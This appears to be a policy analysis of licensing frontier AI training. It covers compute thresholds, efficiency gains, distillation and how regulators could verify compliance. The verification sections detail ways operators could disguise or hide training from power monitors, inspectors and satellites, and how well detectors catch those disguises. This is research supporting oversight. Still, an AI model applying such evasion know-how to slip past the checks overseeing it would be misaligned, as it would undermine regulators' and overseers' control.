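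*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because as algorithms improve, a fixed amount of compute becomes a less reliable indicator of a given level of capability. But a law could not just require a licence for the top 20, since a developer would not know before training where its model would rank. The regulator would have to turn the ranking into a compute threshold and announce it in advance.

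A regulator using a relative threshold must know the size of the largest training run. It could require domestic developers to report their compute, but a foreign company might keep its total secret or exaggerate it. The leading developer could also free its rivals from licensing by training a much larger model. If the record rose from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, a threshold set at one tenth of the record would rise from 10^26 to 10^27, and a run of 5 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence, although it would be no safer.

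With fivefold annual growth, a run one tenth the size of the record matches the record from about 17 months earlier. A licence that exempted it would leave out developers less than a year and a half behind the leader. This gap is serious if developers who are behind are the most tempted to take risks, as some of the game theory suggests.

If the regulator refused applications and no larger runs took place, the record for training compute would stop rising, and so would a threshold set relative to it. More developers would then reach the threshold as chips became cheaper, just as they would with a fixed one. A relative threshold therefore keeps the number of applicants small only while the largest runs keep growing, and supporters of a slowdown want to prevent that growth.

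### Counting runs or counting clusters

The law could instead require a licence for any cluster above a certain size. This would apply before anyone had planned a particular run, and would cover sites used for experiments or for serving customers. It would also cover many smaller runs on the same chips. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Each takes about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so none would need a licence under a per-run threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

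A modest cluster can do a large run if it has enough time. A developer willing to train for nine months could reach 10^26 FLOP with about 4,300 H100s and 10^27 with about 43,000. To cover every site that could do a 10^27 run in that time, the cluster threshold would have to be about 43,000 H100 equivalents. At New Carlisle's ratio of compute to power, that is a site of about 55 megawatts. Epoch AI mostly tracks sites that will have at least 100 megawatts when complete, so this threshold would eventually cover most of the 96 sites on its list and probably others. The regulator would then have to license around a hundred sites to control perhaps ten runs.

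A threshold of 500,000 H100 equivalents would cover only the five largest sites in the table. But an owner could build a site just below that size and pass 10^27 FLOP in 23 days. The threshold would also become outdated quickly, since the compute of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The number of clusters caught also depends on how a cluster is defined. Epoch AI groups buildings with a common owner or operator if they are less than about 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. That is sensible for counting buildings, but a licensing law would also have to cover distant sites working on the same training run.

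Owners of clusters above 43,000 H100 equivalents could register them and report who uses them, while only developers planning a training run above 10^27 FLOP would need a licence. Because a few companies own most of the large sites, a hundred registered clusters would have far fewer than a hundred owners.

### Where the threshold would have to be now

The threshold would have to be about 10^27 FLOP to apply to only a handful of developers in December 2026. Epoch AI's central forecast is that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. If the number above 10^27 trails the number above 10^26 by a year, it will be about 10 by then. Most of those would probably come from the five leading American developers, with perhaps one or two from other large American companies or from China.

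On the same assumption, about 30 models would be above 10^27 FLOP by the start of 2028, so the threshold would single out frontier runs for little more than a year. If the largest run is already 5 × 10^27 FLOP and the record keeps growing fivefold a year, 10^27 will be less than a tenth of the record within about five months. If the largest run has only just passed 10^27, that will take about 17 months.

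A threshold would have to rise about fivefold each year to keep applying to equally few developers. If a law took effect in two years, its threshold would have to start at about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP to cover as few developers as 10^27 does now. Colossus 2 would need about 260 days for a run that size, using all its current chips. Before the law took effect, developers could do training runs more than ten times the size of Grok 4's without a licence.

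## Whether training compute tracks danger

A threshold that rises fivefold a year would keep the number of licences small, but it would also exempt ever larger training runs. That would be safe only if the compute needed to build a dangerous model were rising too, but it is falling. Compute is still a fairly good guide to which models lead the field at a given moment, though a much worse one to which of the others could do serious harm.

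### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relate loss to model size, data and compute. In the simplest version,

log(loss) = a + b × log(compute)

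where b is negative. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by the same percentage. If b were −0.05, for example, the cut would be about 11%.

Developers can predict a large model's loss from small trial runs, but they have more trouble predicting its abilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. But many dangerous tasks are also all-or-nothing, such as breaking into a computer system.

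*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results on 46 standard language tasks. Only 18 of them (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as the loss fell. On the others, performance was erratic, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or got worse. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, reports that loss does correspond to ability as long as the training data stay the same. This finding is more useful to a developer comparing its own models than to a regulator, because rival companies train on different data.

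All these tasks measure general ability. A model's danger also depends on who can use it and how well its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests, and a scaling law covers neither.

### How well compute predicts test scores

A regulator could also check how closely compute predicts test scores directly, without using loss. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied how 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 scored on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. After separating the effect of compute from those of release date and developer, they found that tenfold more compute would typically raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

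Compute explained only 32% of the differences in scores across all the models, but it mattered much more for the best ones. It accounted for 77% of the performance of the best model from the earliest period and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best from the latest period. The 88% figure depends on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 FLOP to train, eight times the largest run on Epoch AI's list. But when Mertens and colleagues left out all estimates from the same outside source, compute was still the main reason the best scores rose.

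They also found that efficiency varied widely within companies. After adjusting for compute and release date, they found that a model at the 90th percentile of its developer's range used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. That gap is wider than the tenfold difference between the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the Californian threshold of 10^26.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into a single scale of capability. Within three generations of Meta's Llama models, each tenfold increase in compute raised the score by about the same amount, roughly 70% of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Yet OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it put more effort into the later training of a smaller model.

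Epoch AI uses the same method for its Capabilities Index. The table pairs some of Epoch AI's published scores with its estimates of training compute.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
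| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Of the six models, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered only Grok 4. A threshold of 10^25 would have missed DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 but covered GPT-4, which is easily the weakest. Epoch AI calls its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and score differences of a point or two mean little. But Grok 4 apparently took 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 for about the same score. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 were ten times too high, it would still have taken almost nine times as much.

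### Algorithmic efficiency

Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4, and developers keep finding better training methods and preparing better data, which reduces the compute needed for a given ability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others, estimated that the compute needed falls about threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 1.2 × 10^24 in four.

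More recent estimates are mostly higher. The table applies four of them to the same ability.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate from | After 1 year (FLOP) | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | The 2024 paper | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^22 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI newsletter (2026) | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^22 |
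| 20-fold | MIRI (2025) | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^20 |

In the last case, a single H100 could do the training in about a week. Nobody has seen progress that fast continue for four years. All these estimates are also very uncertain. The tenfold figure is Anson Ho's personal guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and he gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of only 2-fold to 6-fold.

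Even the slowest rate in the table greatly reduces costs within a few years. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million in 2024. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year and the amount of compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, an ability that required such a run in 2024 will cost about $220,000 by 2028.

The estimates differ partly because the 2024 paper covered only pre-training up to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) included later stages of training and measured how quickly others can match an ability once somebody has shown it. MIRI took a series of scores on a general index and tracked how fast the least compute used to reach each one fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold, but rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold.

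A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought this spread showed that the method was unreliable, and suspected that newer models do better on popular tests than in real use. The critic still predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model's score would fall about 13-fold in a year, but expected that figure to overstate real progress. So the two sides disagreed more about the method than about the likely result.

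Developers with small clusters may gain less from new methods than the averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. One was the move from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, the transformer needed 6 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, a licence that stopped the largest runs from growing would also slow efficiency gains. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates the results to 10^23. Ho thinks better data also explain much of the progress, and a small developer can use better data as easily as a large one.

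A regulator that lowered its threshold to keep up would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that regulating by compute would probably no longer be feasible if an ordinary graphics card could one day train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Developers now give most leading models a large amount of reinforcement learning after pre-training. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Models trained this way, called reasoning models, work through many intermediate steps before they answer.

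Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from roughly ten times the training compute. On those tests, a reasoning model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would do about as well as an older kind of model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but only the older model would need a licence under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Heim and Koessler want to count only pre-training compute, but they cite estimates that later improvements can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Counting the later training stages, as EU law does, would not have accounted for these gains in 2024. In the most extreme language-model case Heim and Koessler knew of, fine-tuning used about 14% as much compute as pre-training. At that ratio, a model pre-trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have a total of only 2.3 × 10^25.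 Counting the later stages makes more difference now that developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute used in leading training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, and that improvements in pre-training and post-training methods are each equivalent to tripling compute each year. Together these amount to about 40-fold growth a year, but a compute threshold measures only the 4.5-fold part. The post-training figure is an informal estimate from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

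Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that nearly every major regulation of frontier AI was based on the assumption that larger pre-training runs are the main source of new abilities, and that this assumption was becoming outdated. Leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs, and some prominent researchers expected companies to run short of training text. One estimate put the world's supply at around 300 trillion tokens, when leading models were already using about 15 trillion. Caputo expected more companies to reach the frontier by more varied routes, so that regulators could no longer track it by watching a few big companies.

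GPT-5, which came out seven months later, fits this argument well because it used less training compute than GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop, and some developers have probably passed 10^27 FLOP since. Mertens and colleagues found that compute was the dominant factor in progress at the frontier, but they left out reasoning models, which concerned Caputo most. When they added ten reasoning models as a check, compute remained the largest factor but explained less of the progress.

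A developer or user can also improve results by using more compute for inference, either letting a model reason for longer or having it make many attempts and keeping the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a training threshold might match one above it this way. However, performance often stops improving after a point. A model like GPT-4, given 100,000 times its usual inference compute, might be unable to use most of it.

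The same article suggests keeping a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. Most leading models now fit that description, so in practice the lower threshold would decide whether they needed a license. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance. A licensing authority would find that difficult before training because nobody yet knows how much inference future users will pay for. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing rules and finds that all those with a compute threshold apply it to training and none attaches a duty to inference.

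Unlike training, heavy inference has to be paid for again with each task, which limits how widely people can use it. This limit offers less protection against a criminal, who may need only one success, and it is weakening as prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, so a task that costs $10,000 today might cost between $100 and $400 in two years.

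### Distillation and open-weight models

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on many answers from a strong model (the teacher). The student learns from finished work that the teacher's developer used a great deal of compute to make possible.

The student's extra training can take very little compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Training a student with 7 billion parameters on that many tokens once would take about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or two days on one H100. Pre-training the student takes far more compute, but a developer can download a pre-trained model for free.

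A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 93% on a set of mathematics problems, against R1's 97%, but on difficult science questions it scored 49%, against R1's 72%. Epoch AI thinks distillation lets a developer come close to the frontier across a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The savings can be much bigger for one narrow ability. This matters for licensing because someone planning a cyberattack needs a model that is good at hacking and may not care about its other abilities.

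A licence would also have some effect on distilled models, because they are trained on a stronger model's answers. Delaying the strongest models would delay copies of them. The licence could also require a developer to restrict who buys access, or to watch for customers who collect answers in bulk, as Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing.

Open-weight models are models whose developers have published the parameters, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The true gap may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber ability at six to seven months.

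The leading open-weight model in that comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In another test, it built working attacks on Firefox from security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users, at about $1,000 per attack. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai's earlier GLM-4.7 took 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. GLM-5.3 could have taken 20 times as much and still been below a threshold of 10^26. A developer that stays below the threshold can therefore publish a model with dangerous skills a few months after the licensed companies reach them.

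### Compute as a first filter

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she raises real problems but misunderstands what a threshold is for. They want it only as a first filter before capability tests. If a regulator imposes precautions based on compute alone, it should be able to lift them when tests show the model is harmless.

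Supporters of compute thresholds accept that risk estimates and capability tests track danger better than compute does, but they know of no other measure that is cheap enough and available early enough to serve as the filter. They also think the link between compute and risk will probably weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust the threshold.

This answers half of the objection. Tests can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but a dangerous model below the threshold is never tested. A filter set at 10^25 FLOP would have let Kimi K2.5 through untested, although that model scored about as well as Grok 4. If the rule is meant mainly for dangers that only the most advanced model in the world could pose, a compute threshold will probably catch that model. But if the main concern is an ability that last year's best models already had, such as finding flaws in software,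 the filter will miss more and more models that have it.

A lower threshold would reduce this problem, but it suits a duty to notify or to run tests better than it suits a licence.

### Models that do AI research inside a company

Many supporters of a slowdown worry most about automated AI research, which may never involve a release. A company could train a model, keep it for its own staff and use it to do this research. A training threshold would not cover the research if each experiment was small, and a release rule would not apply. If the research succeeded, the company could build its next model with less compute, perhaps below the threshold.

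There are signs of this beginning. Claude writes a high share of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that people working on OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. MIRI notes that OpenAI has announced plans for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

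Such research would speed itself up if its returns were greater than 1, meaning that doubling the total research effort so far more than doubles efficiency. Each improvement would then make the next one come sooner, and the result could be what researchers call a software intelligence explosion. Ho writes that existing estimates fall on both sides of 1 and that all of them are weak. He expects a shortage of compute to hold the process back, because many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones. He still gives about a 15% chance that AI could improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a single year. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP would then take 10^21, which one H100 could supply in 12 days.

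A training licence could deal with part of this by setting conditions on how the company uses the model afterwards. The AI Futures Project has proposed one such condition, which would keep a new model out of AI research for nine months. But such conditions would bind only companies that needed a licence, and a model good enough to help with research may not need a record-breaking training run.

### Other triggers for a licence

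Lawmakers could base the duty to apply on something other than training compute. The table compares the main options.

| Trigger | When a regulator can know it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Efficient, distilled and heavily post-trained models |
| Effective compute (compute adjusted for efficiency) | Before training, if the developer discloses its methods | Gains that the developer hides or misjudges |
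| Capability tests | During or after training | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| A company's total compute or research budget | Before training | Small companies that build on others' models |
| Number of users | After release | Models kept inside a company |

A threshold could use effective compute, which adjusts raw compute for the efficiency of the training methods. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP using methods ten times as efficient as a reference model's would count as 2 × 10^26. This adjustment is hard to calculate because experts looking at the same evidence disagree by a factor of ten or more about the yearly gain in efficiency.

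Capability tests come closest to measuring what people fear, and the US government already uses a classified one for cyber skills. But they come too late to trigger a licence to train. A law could get around this by requiring any developer whose latest model showed dangerous abilities in a test to get permission for its next large training run. This would cover an efficient developer with little compute, as long as it submitted its models for testing, but would miss a newcomer's first model.

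A trigger based on a company's total compute would cover the experiments and internal research that a threshold on single training runs leaves out. Experiments account for most of AI companies' compute spending, according to Epoch AI. Companies would also find it harder to avoid such a trigger by splitting a project into smaller runs. The trigger would exempt universities and most start-ups. But it would miss small companies that fine-tune or distil someone else's model, and a large group might try to avoid it by moving its research into a separate firm.

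Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, and with the number of users to find the most widely used. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sorts models into tiers on four measures, with the highest result deciding the tier. Compute could move a model to a stricter tier but never to a looser one, and tests of dangerous abilities would count most in deciding who faces the strictest rules.

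Each measure added in this way lets fewer dangerous models escape the law but brings more developers under it. A licence with several triggers would lose some of the simplicity that made a high threshold attractive. Lawmakers could preserve some of that simplicity by licensing only the few companies with the most compute and requiring everyone above a lower level, such as 10^24 FLOP, to test their models and report the results. The regulator would then have to find developers who did not report, and 1,000 H100s can finish a run of that size in less than two weeks.

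## Whether compliance could be checked

If developers report their own training runs, the regulator has to check that the reported sizes are accurate and that nobody is training in secret. Reported runs are easier to check than secret ones because the regulator knows where the chips are and whom to ask. The table shows how far the main methods had progressed by early December 2026.

| Method | What it checks | Readiness |
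|---|---|---|
| Comparing several estimates of a run | Declared runs | Usable now under EU law |
| Cloud companies' records | Declared and secret runs | Records exist for billing; using them for checks is a proposal |
| Auditors inside companies | Declared runs | Proposed |
| Re-running samples of the training | Declared runs | Proposed |
| Power and current sensors | Hidden work on known chips | Tested on single chips and in simulations |
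| Devices that monitor a cluster's network | Hidden work on known chips | Proposed |
| Chips that report or limit their own use | Declared and secret runs | A few features exist; the rest are proposals |
| Chip sales records | Undeclared clusters | In use for estimates; a compulsory registry is a proposal |
| Satellite images | Undeclared clusters | In use |
| Electricity-grid data | Undeclared clusters | In use against power theft, not yet for AI |
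| Site inspections | Declared and secret runs | Routine in other industries; proposed for AI |
| Whistleblowers | Declared and secret runs | EU law protects them |

### Checking the size of a declared run

The easiest check is to estimate a training run's compute in more than one way. In a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator ask for one estimate based on the model's parameters and training data and another based on the number of chips and how long they ran. The regulator could then make a third estimate from the electricity used. The AI Act already lets the Commission request this information.

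Honest estimates of training compute can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues give a gap of more than tenfold as their example of an implausible one. If a developer declared 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the threshold of 10^27, but ran 100,000 chips for 116 days, which is enough for about 10^27, the regulator would see only a twofold gap. That would not prove the declaration false. If the developer falsified all its figures consistently, the regulator would see no gap.

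Cloud companies can supply compute figures independently of the developer. Their billing records already show how many chips each customer uses and for how long. A customer with tens of thousands of closely connected chips is probably doing a large training run, and multiplying the chips' combined speed by the time used gives the most compute it could have used. These records are weaker evidence when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, as at Google, and a developer could split its work among several providers. European regulators would also need foreign help, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could voluntarily obtain the records as proof of compliance.

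The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a stricter arrangement. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would confirm the notification before giving the developer access to a large cluster. The board considers this technically feasible and says it could support a licensing system.

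The AI Futures Project proposes putting auditors inside the company, where they could see more. The group thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough on their own if the government imposed harsh penalties.

A regulator that did not trust the company's records could repeat parts of the training. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data used in each interval. The regulator would rerun a random sample of the intervals on its own secure chips and check whether each produced the next saved copy. If a tenth of the intervals were falsely recorded, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30).

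Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list what is still missing, including secure clusters for the re-runs and ways to detect code and data designed to defeat the re-runs. Re-running also shows only that the declared training took place. The same chips might have run something else in the remaining time.

### Looking for hidden work on known chips

Power use can reveal hidden training. In a large training run, all the chips calculate, exchange their results and start again roughly once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly. Power use during inference is more irregular because users' requests come and go.

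Chips already report their own power use and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these readings from nine types of chip to recognise training with about 98% accuracy, though detection fell to 43% against the most effective disguise. But the readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could invent them or replay old ones.

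Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of work. Their detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not seen before. They also tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28–69%. The detector caught three of them at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect a characteristic dip in current raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%.

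An inspector may not anticipate every way an operator could disguise training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore tested a detector that learns only what permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. On the test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. A serious weakness is that the detector can learn to accept training if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording the permitted work, and the inspector gets no warning that this has happened.

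Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's used a very small model. A regulator would more likely have one meter for a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observations revealed at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale experiments, training with that disguise took 93–267% more compute to get the same result. The researchers had no measurements from a real data centre, and they warn that other equipment with a similar rhythm of power use could set off the alarm.

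Recognising training is easier than measuring how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that the energy per operation varies widely with the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. In the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. One actual schedule hid work equal to at least 41% of capacity.

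The worst case fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions, which included letting the inspector re-run the declared work. For a cluster that could do 2 × 10^27 FLOP during the inspection period, 5.9% of capacity would still be more than 10^26 FLOP. A meter combined with re-runs might therefore be precise enough for a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, but not for one of 10^26.

Baker and colleagues also propose devices that would copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Owners could add some versions to existing clusters, but engineers still have to develop the analysis and find or build suitable hardware.

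### Chips that report or limit their own use

Some compliance checks could be built into the chips. The newest chips offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code on data that neither shows the other. An evaluator could test a developer's model this way without seeing the model or revealing the test. More ambitious designs would have the chip keep a secure log of its work, or enforce licensing directly by stopping work unless a regulator renewed a digital licence.

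In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) include such digital licences and built-in compute limits in their plan for a global "pause button", but acknowledge that some of the mechanisms are not ready. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found experts deeply divided about how hard it would be to develop hardware that rival states could rely on. The most optimistic estimate was two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic experts thought it was impossible. Even a good design would take a few years to reach enough of the world's chips, and a rival government would have to be convinced that the manufacturer had not built in a back door.

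### Finding clusters that nobody declared

All these methods assume that the regulator knows where the chips are. A search for chips whose locations it doesn't know can begin with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

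That figure also gives a rough idea of how large chip smuggling could be. Nobody has an exact count, because smugglers who evade US export controls avoid leaving records. Many of the missing chips probably have lawful owners who never attracted attention. But a company can also resell chips or move them abroad after the records show it as their owner. If even a tenth of the missing million ended up in one cluster, that cluster could reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months. Smuggling therefore threatens a high threshold only if somebody can bring a great many smuggled chips together unnoticed.

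A compulsory registry could track each new chip from the factory to the data centre, which is practical because few companies make advanced chips. A chip could also prove roughly where it is by answering coded messages from computers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. These measures would do little to find chips that have already disappeared. To help detect secret training on rented chips, cloud companies could check the identity of large customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering.

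Satellite images can reveal large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a classifier recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power draw of a cluster of 10,000 H100s. It missed all the smaller ones, though there were only four.

Deliberate concealment makes the search harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten think even a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes underwater sites as possible but very hard to maintain. Their construction would probably be easier to spot by satellite than the finished sites. Underground sites and ordinary-looking industrial buildings would be more practical for hiding a cluster.

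Electricity records could expose much smaller clusters. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated that even 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Businesses rarely use power so steadily; only six did in a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts. Utilities have already used such records to catch electricity thieves. The Canadian utility BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its grid with the power its customers' meters recorded, and cut theft by cannabis growers by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that a typical grower's site used about as much power as 16 H100s.

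A small cluster inside a large business would not stand out, so inspectors would have to visit. Parshall estimated that about 235,000 US sites use enough power to hide 16 chips, and that a secret run of 10^26 FLOP within two years would need about 131 such clusters. If inspectors visit a random fraction f of the sites, they miss all 131 clusters with a probability of about (1 − f)^131. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, f has to be about 2.3%, or roughly 2,650 visits a year. The result depends strongly on the size of the run:

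| Size of secret run (FLOP) | Clusters of 16 chips | Visits a year for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,000 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,650 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 270 |

US workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, so all three figures are conceivable. The last would rise to about 800 if the clusters were also spread among much larger businesses. But the calculation assumes that every visit to the right site finds the cluster, that the chips use power from the grid, and that the electricity data are accurate. A cheating government could falsify those data.

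People may expose a secret project before any monitoring device detects it. Baker and colleagues think states could use whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work soonest, because these methods need no new technology. EU rules protecting whistleblowers already apply to breaches of the AI Act. The chance of a leak depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a year, independently of the others, a project with 100 people would have a 63% chance of being reported that year, and one with 10 people would have about a 10% chance.

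### Training spread over many sites

Finding large clusters would matter less if a developer could train a frontier model on many small ones. Chips training a model normally exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy for many steps and combine the copies only occasionally, so ordinary internet connections can be enough. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the largest published run of this kind used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly one two-thousandth of 10^27 FLOP.

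Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated larger runs and concluded that clusters too small to need registration under MIRI's draft treaty could together carry out runs that exceed the thresholds in European and Californian law. The hardware would cost under $2 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP and nearly $4 billion for one of 10^26. These figures are extrapolated from much smaller experiments and are sensitive to the assumptions. Parshall revised the simulator, assumed faster connections, and found that a 10^26 run would need far fewer sites.

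A patient cheat might not need many sites at all. Parshall calculated that about 20,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in two years. Today, newer chips and methods would make such a slow run pointless. A simple formula by Epoch AI puts the longest run worth starting at

T = 1/(h + s + i) years

where h, s and i are the yearly growth rates of the computing power a dollar buys, of algorithmic efficiency and of spending, each expressed as a natural logarithm. If these grow 1.37-fold, 3-fold and 3.5-fold a year, as Rahman assumes they do now, T is 1/(0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25), or about four and a half months. If a strict treaty reduced growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, T would be about two years. A successful slowdown would therefore give cheats more time and let them manage with fewer chips.

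A high threshold assumes that frontier training happens in a handful of huge clusters. This will still be true of companies that train openly and want results quickly, but the assumption is weaker for a secret project under a long-lasting agreement. Even then, a single site with 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 megawatts, and satellites would probably detect it unless its owner disguised it well.

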